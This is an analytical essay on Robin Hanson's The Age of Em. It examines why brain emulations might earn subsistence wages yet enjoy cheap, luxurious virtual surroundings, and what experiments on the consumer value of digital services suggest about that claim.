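# Virtual Luxury on Subsistence Wages in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em

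## What ems are and why their wages would fall to subsistence

A brain emulation, or "em", is a computer model of one particular human brain, detailed enough to respond to the world as that brain would. Nobody has built one, but in *The Age of Em* the economist Robin Hanson (2016) assumes that people eventually will, and applies standard economics, physics and social science to the society that follows. In that society, ems do nearly all the work, earn little more than the cost of the computers they run on, and spend their leisure in virtual surroundings of great comfort and beauty. Whether such poverty and such luxury can go together depends first on what kind of poverty this is and why it would arise.

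Hanson described how to make an em in io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, an interview he gave while he was still writing the book. The makers would scan a brain in fine spatial and chemical detail, work out a mathematical model of how incoming signals change each type of brain cell and what it sends on, and then combine the models according to the scan. Nobody would have to understand how the whole brain thinks, which separates an em from a program that merely imitates a person. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a diary. A language model trained on someone's diary will write like the diarist, but it will probably make up an answer if a user asks about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

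Hanson assumes that ems are easy to copy and can run at different speeds, at a cost roughly proportional to speed. A "kilo-em", which runs at a thousand times human speed, experiences almost three years of subjective time in one calendar day. He also assumes that brains remain too complex and too poorly understood to redesign usefully, beyond a limited set of tweaks, so ems stay recognisably human. If engineers could redesign brains freely, they might remove everything that did not help with the job, including a taste for pleasant rooms.

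### How copying lowers the wage

The wage argument is much older than the book. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, called ems "uploads" and imagined one who works as a contract lawyer and has no strong feelings about having more of herself around. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her spouse, her job and her paintings, and the copy would start with none of them. Hanson supposes that she will agree if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, which he takes to depend on whether its income would cover some minimum standard of living. While lawyers earn well above that minimum, the copy could even borrow the price of its own hardware, repay the loan out of its wages and still come out ahead, so nobody would need to pay for it as a gift.

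So she keeps making copies. Each one already knows contract law, with no childhood or law school to pay for, and each adds to the supply of contract lawyers, which lowers fees a little. She stops when fees fall to the lowest income she would accept on a copy's behalf.

Many uploads might refuse to do any of this, but it would hardly matter, because a handful of willing lawyers, just enough that they cannot conspire to keep fees up, could fill the profession with copies of themselves and displace everyone who holds out for more. Bill Woolsey, commenting at Econlib (2016), where the economist Bryan Caplan criticised the book, asked what would keep the process going, since Malthus's population grew because people have a sex drive, but nobody produces an em as a by-product of pleasure. The 1994 essay's answer is profit. As long as a worker earns more than its hardware costs, somebody can make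 money by financing another.

In the io9 interview Hanson reduced the result to a sum:

*wage = hardware cost + (training cost ÷ number of trained copies) + whatever extra payoff it takes to get two productive ems competing for that type of job*

Dividing the cost of training among many copies can greatly reduce the cost of each hour they work. Suppose training for a trade uses as much computer time as a whole career in it. Training would then double the cost of each hour worked if only one em practised the trade, but add only a millionth if a million copies did.

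A standard production function shows how far the copying goes. Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, uses one to study AI and human pay, and it fits ems equally well. Let output be *Y = A·Lᵃ·Kᵇ*, where *L* is the number of workers, *K* is other capital such as factories, *A* is the level of technology, and the exponents are positive and add up to no more than 1. In a competitive market a worker earns what one more worker would add to output:

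*w = a·A·Lᵃ⁻¹·Kᵇ*

Since *a* is below 1, the wage falls as *L* rises. In this model, investors add ems until the wage equals the hardware cost *h*. If *a* is one half, and capital and technology stay fixed, halving *h* makes the em population four times as large. Each em then earns half as much, while ems as a group earn twice as much. Cheaper hardware therefore leads to more ems, but each em's wage still only covers its hardware cost.

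Capital and technology would also grow, and Barnett thinks this could hold human wages up for many years, but it would do less for em wages. If new factories make each em more productive, em hardware becomes a better investment, and investors build more of it until its return is no better than a factory's. The prediction is that em wages will be low relative to the cost of em hardware, which is possible even in a booming economy.

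In the book, Hanson expects almost all wages to lie within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting an em's hardware and supporting utilities, once about 1,000 scanned humans have given rise to competing ems and about 1,000 useful mind tweaks are available. Most differences in pay would disappear too. In a passage Caplan quotes at Econlib, Hanson points out that employers now hire few lawyers relative to janitors because lawyers cost more. If lawyers were as easy to copy as janitors, employers would hire more lawyers.

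Ems also work long hours, perhaps 12 in each subjective day. That figure affects how one reads the factor of four. An em that works 12 hours but runs for all 24 has to earn two hours' worth of hardware in every hour on the job. For such an em, an hourly wage of twice the hourly hardware cost leaves nothing over. (Short-lived copies that Hanson calls "spurs", which end or retire when their task is done, avoid most of the idle hours.)

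### What "subsistence" means here

The 1994 essay defines subsistence wages as the level at which any further cut in workers' standard of living would lower their productivity, and hence their pay, so much that they could not afford even the lower standard. An em's subsistence includes hardware, power and cooling, as well as rest, a share of the training bill, and whatever comfort it needs to work well. Competition removes what Hanson called "frills", meaning consumption that does not pay for itself in long-run productivity. Hanson thinks virtual surroundings are frills that cost almost nothing, so removing them would save very little.

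Hanson tells readers who find this frightening that almost every animal has lived on near-subsistence wages, as did almost all humans until a few hundred years ago and as a billion people still do. Caplan objected at Econlib that no middle-class parent would feel better on hearing that their child was destined for the same fate as nearly every animal that ever lived. Hanson replied that calling a fact worth remembering is not the same as saying "don't worry". Their disagreement is partly verbal, because "subsistence" can mean a low wage, having few goods, or a bad life.

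A low wage here means one close to the cost of keeping the worker going. This is distinct from having few goods and from having a bad life. The three usually went together for a poor peasant, because food took most of what he earned, leaving him with little else and often cold, ill or hungry. Hanson's historical comparison establishes that wages near subsistence are normal. It would show that ems also have few goods or bad lives only if they resembled the peasant in those respects too, and Hanson says that they need not. His ems earn little more than their upkeep, yet nothing forces hunger, sickness, grime or physical pain on them.

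People with income from property can also consume more than their wages would buy. In an earlier Econlib post, Caplan restates Hanson's view that intelligent machines would earn only subsistence, while the far less numerous humans would live off their investments and continue to consume well above it. An em with savings could do the same, whatever its wage.

In his review, Bayesian Investor's *The Age of Em* (2016), Peter McCluskey asks whether wages "near" subsistence would be 1 percent above it or 50 percent. He thought that Hanson hinted at 50, and worried that short summaries of the book would blur the difference. The difference matters because a worker who earns 50 percent more than it needs can save, take time off or turn down a bad job, while one with a 1 percent margin can do very little of that.

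Hanson later worked out part of the answer in *Boost For Being Best*, draft text for the 2018 paperback that he posted on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He estimated that, with about ten billion people to choose from, the best in the world at a given task is slightly more than 3 percent more productive than the second best. The best "clan" (all the copies descended from one original human) can keep that difference. On a 70-hour week, that would give each worker about 20 extra minutes of leisure a day. If the gaps between top ems were more like those between the richest people, about 10 percent, each worker would get an extra hour. Hanson considers the 20 minutes an underestimate, but both 3 and 10 percent are much closer to McCluskey's 1 percent than to his 50 percent.

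One commenter on that post thought there should be no margin at all, because any em earning more than its computer time costs would lose its job to another em, perhaps its own copy, willing to work for a cent less rather than stop existing. Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that a clan pays to train and market its members and takes a share of their wages in return, under contracts that forbid them to work for bare subsistence, and that clans without such contracts go bankrupt. The commenter asked what would enforce a contract against an em facing deletion. The answer was that clans that fail to enforce their contracts disappear, which explains why clans would want enforcement better than how they would get it. But if Hanson is right, most of the money above hardware cost goes to repay the clan, so a wage of two or three times hardware cost could leave the em with very little to spend.

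McCluskey also suggests that ems could just as well be called rich people with high living expenses. He doubts that any objective unit of value could settle which description is right, and he seems to be correct. An em's pay is tiny when measured in hours of its own running costs, but it may be enormous when measured in virtual houses, if those are as cheap as Hanson believes. A mild form of this already exists in expensive cities, where someone on a large salary pays most of it in rent. McCluskey saw only one passage where the choice of description made a difference, Hanson's discussion of whether ems deserve charity more than people alive today. Most ems in the scenario seemed to him too comfortable for poverty to be a reason to favor them.

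### What the wage argument depends on

Wages would fall to subsistence only if copying ems cost little or nothing and faced few or no legal restrictions. Hanson grants that strong global coordination could restrict copying, but thinks this would require a level of surveillance that is hard to achieve. He told io9 that minimum wages could also raise em pay, though a jurisdiction that imposed them would fall behind its competitors, and employers would have a growing incentive to run hidden copies.

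For wages to fall to subsistence, ems must also compete with one another. The passage that Caplan quotes explicitly assumes that enough ems will copy themselves to fill new openings and that they have not organised to limit competition. A cartel of clans could keep wages up if its members kept to the agreement, but the incentive to defect would be very large, since a single defector could supply a million workers.

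Hanson has always been explicit that the argument also assumes no machine can do the same work for less. The first section after the introduction in his 1994 essay is titled "If A.I. Is Hard", and in the essay the upload era ends when human-level AI arrives at competitive hardware cost. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he described the book as an account of the world if ems are the first cheap human-level AI. He expected other AI to be less than halfway to human abilities when ems appeared. He based this on an informal survey in which he asked veteran AI researchers how far their own subfields had come in twenty years. They typically said 5 to 10 percent of the way to human level, a pace at which the whole distance would take two to four centuries. McCluskey, reviewing the book in 2016, already counted the slow arrival of AI among its most uncertain assumptions.

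The assumption has turned out to be wrong, because AI has come first. By late 2026 AI systems do long stretches of skilled work in programming, mathematics and research, while brain emulation has reached about the level of the fruit fly. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes a model that the company Eon Systems showed in March, in which 139,255 simulated neurons make a simulated fly's body walk and groom itself. The model cannot form memories, and a human emulation with that defect could not learn a job.

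Human brains are much further off. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, and that researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Reconstruction has become far cheaper, falling from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm to around $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 each, the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would still cost more than $8 trillion. Stanford's new "digital twin" of the human brain will not close the gap. The team plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Such scans blur thousands of neurons together, so the model will predict patterns of activity without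 copying the wiring that produces them.

Suppose ems arrive in a world with capable AI, where an hour of an em's work costs $1 in hardware and an AI system does the same work for 20 cents. No employer would pay the em more than 20 cents, which is 80 cents less than the em needs to exist for that hour. Barnett makes a similar argument about people. Once machines can fully replace workers, wages can fall to the machines' running cost, even if workers need more than that to live. Comparative advantage implies that the em could still find something worth trading, but not that the proceeds would cover its hardware bill. Running more slowly wouldn't help either, because the em's output per hour would fall along with its cost.

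AI would hurt em wages less while it still did some tasks badly. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson modelled human workers alongside improving machines and found that wages first rise, because machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable, and can later fall as machines take over those tasks too. Ems might enjoy a similar period of rising wages, or keep a few occupations in which customers insist on a human mind. Otherwise, an em would need savings or a patron, and could make a small income last longer by running slowly. Hanson's case for cheap virtual comfort holds up better than his wage forecast, because it compares the cost of simulating a room with the cost of running a brain, and neither depends on competition for the em's job.

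## Why pleasant virtual surroundings would cost an em little

An em's hardware would sit in a hot, crowded tower, with computer racks filling about half the space and cooling pipes the other half. The em would never have to see the tower, because a second program can create virtual surroundings for it. This program sends signals to the em's simulated eyes, ears and skin, reads the movements the em tries to make, and computes what it should see and feel next. Some ems would control robot bodies and have to perceive the physical world, but in the book's *Introduction* Hanson expects most ems to work and play in virtual reality.

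His argument that even poor ems could live somewhere pleasant has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An em's main expense is running its brain.
2. Computing what the em senses, in enough detail for comfort, costs a tiny fraction of that.
3. The cost of computing a scene depends on its detail, and hardly at all on what the real thing would cost to build.
4. So an em whose wage barely covers its brain can still afford beautiful surroundings.

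Hanson says the costs of running an em include computer hardware, energy, cooling, real estate, structural support and communication lines. Nearly all of these costs grow with the amount of computing, so a scenery program that does a thousandth as much computing as the em's brain should add about a thousandth to the bill.

Hanson put the third premise most vividly in a LessWrong discussion of one of his talks, where he wrote that a dirty, smelly hut is just as expensive to simulate as a vast mansion. A physical mansion costs more because it takes more land, stone and labour to build and more fuel and cleaning to maintain, none of which a simulated one needs. In a simulation, marble and mud are both surfaces with a colour and a texture, and the mud may well be harder to draw. Dirt appears only if somebody programs it. Leaving out unpleasant things costs nothing, which is why Hanson can write,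 in a passage quoted in Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, that ems in virtual reality will "never experience hunger, disease, or intense pain".

Bryan Caplan, who later criticised the book, had accepted a version of this conclusion years before. Writing at Econlib in September 2009 about flesh-and-blood descendants, he agreed that population growth could eventually push incomes down to subsistence, but urged care with the word "subsistence". In his account, children become so expensive relative to everything else that the average person can support only two. People could still have "awesome entertainment", along with art, science and virtual reality, because those keep getting cheaper relative to a child. Anyone willing to have one fewer child could buy an enormous amount of fun. For an em, the equivalent expense is its own running time.

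### Cheap scenery and expensive time

Suppose, for illustration, that an em runs at human speed and its brain costs 100 a day. Surroundings at 0.1 percent of that would cost 0.1 a day. (Hanson used 0.1 percent as an example in the LessWrong discussion, not as an estimate.) An extra hour of existence, even an idle one, would cost 100 ÷ 24, or about 4.2, in hardware alone.

| What the em buys | Cost |
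|---|---|
| A day of running its brain | 100 |
| A day of surroundings at 0.1 percent | 0.1 |
| The same surroundings with ten times the computing | 1 |
| One more hour of existence | about 4.2 |

One hour of life therefore costs as much as six weeks of scenery. An em that gave up an hour of life could pay for ten times as much visual detail for the next four days and have some money left. Replacing an hour of work with an hour of leisure costs even more. An em that works 12 hours a day and earns just enough to run for 24 has to make about 8.3 an hour, and it loses that much for every hour it takes off. An em might therefore have luxurious surroundings but very little free time to enjoy them.

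### How much detail is enough

The second premise is the weakest. Hanson concedes that a simulation of a familiar physical place that an em could not tell from the real thing, even on careful examination, might cost many times as much as the em's brain. If it cost ten times as much, the em in the example would pay 1,000 a day for its surroundings. The argument works only if ems can be comfortable with much less than perfect realism.

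Hanson's main evidence is that people already spend long hours in video games, comfortably and fairly productively, although the games use vastly less computing than a human-speed em would need. Caplan made the same point at Econlib (2009), asking who would care whether a simulation was accurate down to the microscopic level. The program can also use less computing by adding detail only where the em looks closely. Hanson does not expect the result to pass for the physical world, and he lists "cartoonish" as well as "pleasing" among the ways the em's world would differ from ours.

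One commenter on the LessWrong discussion objected that even a game as good-looking as *Crysis* would be an unpleasant place to be imprisoned. Another suggested that convincing detail would become the luxury, leaving poor ems in palatial mansions that didn't look, feel, sound or smell quite right. Hanson agreed that very fine detail is expensive for any scene, but doubted that the level of detail an em could buy for 0.1 percent of its brain's cost would usually be disturbing. The second commenter then conceded, saying that *Permutation City*, a novel whose early chapters feature ems that keep killing themselves, had swayed his intuitions.

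He may have conceded too soon. A game supplies sight and sound, while the player's own body and room supply touch, taste, smell and balance, and the player can stop. An em would depend on the computer for all of these senses, perhaps for centuries of subjective time. But some of the discomfort of present-day virtual reality comes from equipment that an em would not have, such as a headset that presses on the nose or an inner ear that senses no movement while the eyes see a lot of it. Games are decent evidence that modest graphics are tolerable, but much weaker evidence about a whole life in virtual surroundings.

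Nobody knows how much computing an em would need, but if it is 10¹⁸ operations a second, 0.1 percent of that is 10¹⁵, about the combined power of ten top gaming graphics cards. One such card can already draw a detailed landscape for a single player, so ten would leave plenty for the other senses. If a more efficient emulation needed only 10¹⁵ operations a second, 0.1 percent would be 10¹², about the power of a games console in 2013. Hanson's ratio is therefore most likely to hold if emulating a brain takes a great deal of computing. Cheaper chips would not change the ratio, because they would reduce both costs by the same proportion, but a more efficient way of emulating brains would make scenery a larger share of the total cost.

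Hanson also suggests saving computation by sending lines and areas straight to the neurons that respond to them, instead of sending an em's eye every point of light and letting the brain find the lines and areas. This would reduce the work of drawing the scene, and perhaps some of the work of emulating the eye. But engineers would need to understand the brain's internal signals, which is hard to reconcile with Hanson's assumption that brains remain poorly understood. They might manage it for the early stages of vision, which neuroscientists understand far better than they understand thought or memory.

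### Designing the mansion

When a commenter asked how hundreds of rooms could cost no more to simulate than one, the answer in the discussion was that an em is only ever in one room at a time, so the computer has to simulate only that room in detail. Games handle large buildings in roughly this way. The method works less well for a terrace with a view across a valley, because the computer has to draw everything in sight, and another commenter joked about a future full of winding passages built to block the view. A mansion costs the same as a hut only when the em can see about the same amount from each.

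Rendering one room at a time does not reduce the cost of designing all the rooms. The biggest games already cost hundreds of millions of dollars to make, mostly for artwork and other content. But many ems can share the cost of one design. If a virtual city costs $500 million to design and a billion ems use it, each one's share is 50 cents. A physical city cannot spread its costs this way, because each additional resident needs another bedroom.

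Ems would be unusually well suited to sharing designs, because the members of a clan begin with identical tastes. A house that delights one member should delight a million others, at least until their experiences have made them different. Ems who meet in the same room could each see the colours and patterns they prefer. The same economics applies to anything that is expensive to create and cheap to copy, and the talk summary in *What if Cheap Emulations?* (Hanson, 2023) includes better art and stories among the attractions of the em world.

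### Luxury at work

Employers might object to pleasant surroundings even if the surroundings were free. In *Superintelligence 18*, an online discussion for readers of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Hanson wrote that ems' bodies and surroundings would look very luxurious to people today. A commenter replied that this would last only as long as luxury did not distract ems from work, because in a competitive enough economy, ems who cared about luxury would lose out to ems who were indifferent to it and focused entirely on their work. Hanson answered that the surroundings would need to be "not overly distracting", which he thought quite consistent with luxury.

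He has a simple test for how much an employer would spend. Surroundings pay for themselves if they raise productivity by more than they cost. Let *h* be the cost of an em's hardware for a day and *v* the value of what it produces. Spending an extra share *s* of the hardware cost on surroundings is worthwhile if it raises output by a proportion *g* such that

*g·v > s·h*

When wages are at bare subsistence, the value of an em's output, *v*, is about equal to its hardware cost, *h*, so spending another 0.1 percent has to raise output by more than 0.1 percent. That is 43 seconds of work in a 12-hour day. At that cost, a window with a view of trees would be worth adding if it prevented one short lapse in attention. Hanson expects most em jobs to produce a few times the hardware cost. If *v* is three times *h*, the required gain falls to about 14 seconds.

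The test also limits how much luxury an employer would provide, because spending stops when the next improvement no longer makes the em work better by enough to cover its cost. Familiar-looking places may pass easily because they prompt people to behave appropriately, which is partly why the book's shared spaces look like offices, bars and parks. A ballroom would probably fail during working hours, but it might pass in the evening if it put the em in a better mood for work.

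The commenter's point about competition is harder to dismiss, because distraction can waste far more than the graphics cost. If a lovely garden outside the office takes up 1 percent of an em's working day, it wastes about seven minutes, a loss ten times the cost of the scenery in the example. But the em could hide the garden during work and still enjoy it in its free time. An em that needs pleasant rooms in its free time is only about 0.1 percent more expensive than one that is happy in a bare cell. If its clan were even 1 percent more productive than the nearest rival, that advantage would be ten times the cost of the scenery. A taste for comfort would therefore decide which clan gets the job only when the two were almost equally productive.

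Most ems at any moment would be spurs, though, and many of them would exist for about an hour to do one task. They would know the garden mainly from memory.

### More scenery or more ems

A reader named Matt raised a different objection in the comments under Caplan's Econlib post. He argued that computing power is finite, so a society must eventually choose between running more virtual brains and giving the existing ones a more compelling world. He thought this was the Malthusian problem with computers in place of farmland.

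He was right that there is a trade-off, but each em gives up very little. If surroundings take 0.1 percent as much computing as brains, the choice is between 1,000 ems with surroundings and 1,001 with none. In a population of a trillion, that adds up to a billion fewer ems, which is a lot to anyone who cares about the number of lives. But an em with no surroundings would see, hear and feel nothing, which few people could bear for long, let alone work through.

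A realistic saving in computing would therefore come from less detailed scenery. Moving everyone from mansions to equally detailed huts would free almost no computing, so Matt's objection applies to detail and has little force against luxury. If reducing the detail halved the computing used for scenery, a trillion ems could make room for about 500 million more. Whether that would be a good exchange depends on how much worse the cruder scenery made a trillion lives, though an investor would consider only whether it made those ems work less well.

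In Hanson's scenario, engineers can make only small changes to ems' brains, so ems' senses stay about as demanding as ours. Matt also expected scenery to need ever more computing as minds gained wider senses and larger memories, and that could happen eventually.

### What stays expensive

Running an em faster would not change scenery's share of the total cost, because both costs rise in proportion to speed. An em at a thousand times human speed, which the book treats as typical, would cost 100,000 a day in the example. Its scenery would also have to change a thousand times as fast, which would cost 100 a day, still 0.1 percent of the total.

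An hour of experience costs about 4.2 at either speed, so running faster does not make leisure cheaper. It only reduces the clock time that the hour takes. Running slower saves money because the em experiences less each day. A retired em at a thousandth of human speed would cost 0.1 a day, as much as the scenery of an em working at human speed, but it would experience less than a minute and a half in that day.

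Meeting other ems can also be expensive. Fast ems notice the delay as light travels between them. Hanson calculates that ems running at a thousand times human speed have to be within about 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. Fast ems with many colleagues or friends therefore need hardware near the centre of a city, where space costs more. Every em at a gathering also has to run for as long as it lasts. For a three-hour ball with 200 human-speed ems, brain time would cost 2,500 and scenery 2.5.

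Servants would cost more than surroundings, because an em who waits at table all day has to be paid for all day. Hanson thought that simulated characters could not replace them. In his chapter summaries, he calls it "usually prohibitively expensive" for a virtual world to have active, intelligent characters that no em is playing. This fits his scenario, in which AI is less than halfway to human abilities when ems arrive, so anything with the wits of a good butler would have to be an em or would cost about as much to run as one.

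This part of the argument is out of date, and updating it makes em life more luxurious. Language models can now hold long conversations in character with little computing. A model that uses 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers it learns in training) for each token, or piece of a word, performs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. Ordinary speech runs at three or four tokens a second, so talking takes about 7 × 10¹¹ operations a second, less than a millionth of the 10¹⁸ supposed earlier for an em. An hour of uninterrupted speech is about 12,600 tokens. At $10 per million tokens, which is in the range that developers have paid for capable models, that hour costs 13 cents, plus the cost of rereading the earlier conversation.

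A butler must also see the room, think before it answers and move a body convincingly. If all that takes a hundred times as much computing as the talking, the character still uses less than 0.01 percent of what the em does. With the leaner emulation, which needs only 10¹⁵ operations a second, the character would use 7 percent, and a household staff of fourteen would cost about as much to run as the em they served. Characters could therefore be a serious expense if ems were cheap to run, but one or two would hardly ever be too expensive. Fast ems might have more trouble with speed than with cost. To chat naturally with an em at a thousand times human speed, a model would have to produce about 3,500 tokens a second, far more than chatbots usually produce.

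AI can also generate the world itself, drawing each frame in response to what a visitor does. This takes much more computing than showing a stored building, because a large neural network has to run many times a second, and it could quickly use up a 0.1 percent budget. But an em would seldom need it, because an AI system could design the mansion once and save it, and an ordinary graphics program could draw it from then on.

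AI characters would not replace other ems for everyone. An em who wants to be served dinner may not care whether the waiter is an AI or another em, but one who wants to eat with an old friend needs that friend's brain to be running, which costs about 4.2 an hour.

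## What cheap digital goods show about the argument

Someone with very little money can now listen to almost any piece of recorded music on a cheap phone. Louis XIV, who kept his own musicians, could not have bought that at any price. A recording may cost a lot to make, but each extra copy costs almost nothing, so the poor can have the same one as the rich. This is also true of films, games, maps and encyclopaedias. A virtual mansion shared by a billion ems would be another such good, and people's experience with the existing ones gives some idea of what it would be worth.

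Hanson uses the comparison sparingly in the book. He cites games as evidence that people can be comfortable with modest graphics, and he expects ems to have more intensely entertaining leisure than people have today. But he groups music, television and video games with mass-produced food and drugs, as "super-stimuli" that people consume far more than is adaptively useful, meaning useful for leaving descendants rather than for happiness. In a September 2009 argument with Caplan, he was more direct about what virtual goods could be worth.

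### Whether virtual growth could go on forever

Hanson had predicted that incomes would eventually fall, because the economy cannot keep growing at today's rates for another ten thousand years, and population can outgrow a slower economy. Caplan was baffled by this and argued in "Virtual Cornucopia", a post at Econlib, that economics is about value, not matter, so growth of 1 percent a year, or even 10, could continue forever inside simulations where each person presides over a private utopia. The economist Tyler Cowen suggested in the comments that this argument helped Hanson's case, since virtual people would end up the easiest thing to produce.

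Hanson (2009) replied in *Limits To Growth* that an economy doubling every 15 years would grow by a factor of about 10²⁰⁰ in ten thousand years. Our galaxy has about 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support 10¹³⁰ of today's world economies. That could mean each atom supporting 10¹⁴⁰ people at today's standard of living, or one person at a standard 10¹⁴⁰ times higher. Hanson thought the first was physically impossible, and he judged the second by asking what gamble someone would accept to get it.

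Imagine a person at subsistence who can choose between two offers. One is a certain move to today's average income, which Hanson put at twenty times subsistence. The other is a small chance, *p*, of a standard of living 10¹⁴⁰ times subsistence, with nothing gained if the gamble fails. Suppose that the value of an income to this person is its square root, which is one way to represent the fact that extra money matters less to those who already have plenty. Subsistence is then worth 1, the certain offer is worth √20, or about 4.5, and the jackpot is worth 10⁷⁰. The gamble is the better choice whenever

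*p·10⁷⁰ + (1 − p)·1 > 4.5*

This is true for any *p* above roughly 3.5 × 10⁻⁷⁰. The person should therefore refuse a guaranteed twentyfold rise in income for a gamble that wins only if 69 ten-sided dice all come up 1. If value rises more slowly, with the fourth root of income, the person should take the gamble only with about half as many dice or fewer, but that choice is hardly more sensible.

Hanson concluded that no experience is so enjoyable that people would prefer such a tiny chance of it to a certain big improvement. In 2021, Holden Karnofsky used a similar gamble in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, in which the player has a 1 in 10⁷¹ chance of a wonderful experience and otherwise dies at once. If every atom in the galaxy were a person and each one played, they would probably all die.

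By the same reasoning, the value of any virtual luxury is limited. We can call the improvement from subsistence to today's average life one unit. If someone would give up a guaranteed unit for a 1 in 1,000 chance of a marvellous virtual life, but not for any smaller chance, then that life is worth about 1,000 units more to them than subsistence. Its value would be unlimited only if they would make that trade for any chance, however small.

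Caplan replied with another hypothetical in "Robin's Atoms", also at Econlib (2009). Suppose the universe contains only one person and a very good virtual reality machine, in which whatever he thinks happens. Caplan asked why we shouldn't call this person's standard of living infinitely higher than ours. A commenter, Jordan Amdahl, pointed out that satisfying infinitely many preferences need not produce infinite value. If the person satisfies his most important preferences first, each later one adds less, and the total may converge, just as 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2.

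Hanson added his own answer to *Limits To Growth*, asking whether the man would accept half his income for most of his life in return for spending a tiny fraction of that life as a god. This is a better test than the dice because it involves no chance. People may refuse a very long shot because they dislike risk, or because nobody has a feel for numbers like 10⁻⁶⁹. A billionth of an 80-year life is about two and a half seconds, and few people would live on half pay for decades to be a god for that long.

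Hanson and Karnofsky both allow that someone might create beings with a far greater capacity for enjoyment than humans have. But ems' brains stay close to human, so the human ceiling on enjoyment applies to them too. Hanson also thought that games and films already provide much of what virtual reality offers. If so, virtual mansions would improve an em's life less than Caplan hoped, but a poor em would also lose little by having a less detailed mansion than a rich em has.

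### What free services are worth to their users

Economists measure the benefit of cheap goods by consumer surplus, the difference between the most someone would pay for a good and its price. For a service people already have, economists can ask how much money someone would want in return for giving it up. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers asked this on a large scale in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being* (2019), and some participants' answers had real consequences.

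*The Digital Welfare of Nations* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023) later applied the method to 39,717 Facebook users, rich and poor, in 13 countries. It offered each user a randomly chosen sum between $5 and $100 to stop using Facebook for a month. Each answer had a 2 percent chance of becoming a real deal, and 113 people received payments. Of the users offered $5, 81 percent refused, as did 24 percent of those offered $100. The median user wanted $31, and national medians ranged from $11 in Romania to $57 in Norway.

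To value other services, the researchers showed people three options at a time, such as losing YouTube or losing Google Maps for a month, and asked which they would most and least like to avoid. They then used the Facebook figure to convert these rankings into money. Ten popular services were worth an estimated $2.52 trillion a year across the 13 countries, about 6 percent of their combined GDP. The total is rough, since only the Facebook offers involved real money and the sample contained only Facebook users. Five of the eight researchers worked for Meta, which owns Facebook, during the study.

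The results for poorer users fit the analogy well. People in the least wealthy areas put about the same dollar value on Facebook as people in the wealthiest. A value of $31 a month is 2.5 percent of an annual income of $15,000, but only a quarter of a percent of $150,000. Since a dollar matters more to poorer people, the same dollar value suggests a larger benefit for them.

Even so, 6 percent is modest. Someone who lost half their income and gained all ten services would be much worse off. Extra time on a service also seems to add less and less value. The third of Facebook users who used it most spent almost 13 times as long on it as the third who used it least, yet valued it only about twice as highly. The comparison is between different people, so it doesn't show what would happen if one person used Facebook more, but it is what one would expect if virtual enjoyment had a ceiling.

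AI chatbots are an even clearer example of something that no fortune could once buy, since even a billionaire could not have bought one in 2015. In March 2026, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up all such tools for a month in return for sums between $1 and $500 (*What is Generative AI Worth?*, 2026). The average value was $124.50, but the median was only about $11, so half of the users would have gone without the tools for a month for about that amount or less. A few users valued them much more highly, and 12 percent refused even $500. The fact that something was once unavailable at any price is therefore a poor guide to how much it improves an ordinary life.

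Users seem to keep most of the benefit, whatever its size. The researchers put the American consumer surplus from these tools at $172 billion a year, while companies earned about $14 billion a year from consumers worldwide. The surplus had reached $183 billion by July 2026, according to Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?*, although the value per user had fallen slightly since March. The designers of virtual mansions would probably keep an even smaller share of the value, because their customers would have so little money to spend.

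### High value and little happiness

Consumer surplus depends on what people choose, and people can choose things that do little for them. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues tested this by paying randomly chosen Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Those who deactivated spent more time with family and friends and watching television alone. They knew less about the news but reported slightly higher well-being than those who stayed on Facebook. Afterwards they used Facebook less than before and asked for less money to give it up again.

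Allcott and other colleagues published two larger experiments in 2025, in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*. People who left Facebook for six weeks before the 2020 election improved by 0.06 standard deviations more on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who left for only one week. The improvement for Instagram was 0.04. These effects are very small, since a gain of 0.06 would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

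Scale explains part of the puzzle. If Facebook is worth $31 a month to someone who earns $5,000 a month, losing it is like a pay cut of 0.6 percent, which would hardly register in a happiness survey. But that would only explain why happiness didn't measurably change, and people who quit felt slightly better. Habit is a likelier reason, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that their own valuations may partly reflect "digital addiction". People also asked a lower price after a month away, which suggests that they had overestimated how much they would miss it.

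How much money someone would want for leaving a service also depends on whether other people stay. If all of someone's friends arrange their parties on Facebook, leaving alone means missing the parties, so that person may want a lot of money to leave. If everyone left together, they would arrange the parties some other way and might lose nothing. Some services are also valuable for reasons that have little to do with mood. Participants in the 13-country study ranked Google Search above meeting friends in person, probably more because it is hard to work without a search engine than because they enjoy searching.

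The experiments do not show that digital goods as a whole are worthless, because they removed one service and left people with everything else on their phones. *Internet, unmet aspirations and the U-shape of life* (2020) cites surveys from several countries in which internet users are generally more satisfied with their lives, though they may differ from non-users in other ways. Social media is also a poor stand-in for a pleasant room, since people may need it only because their friends use it, and it invites them to compare their lives with other people's.

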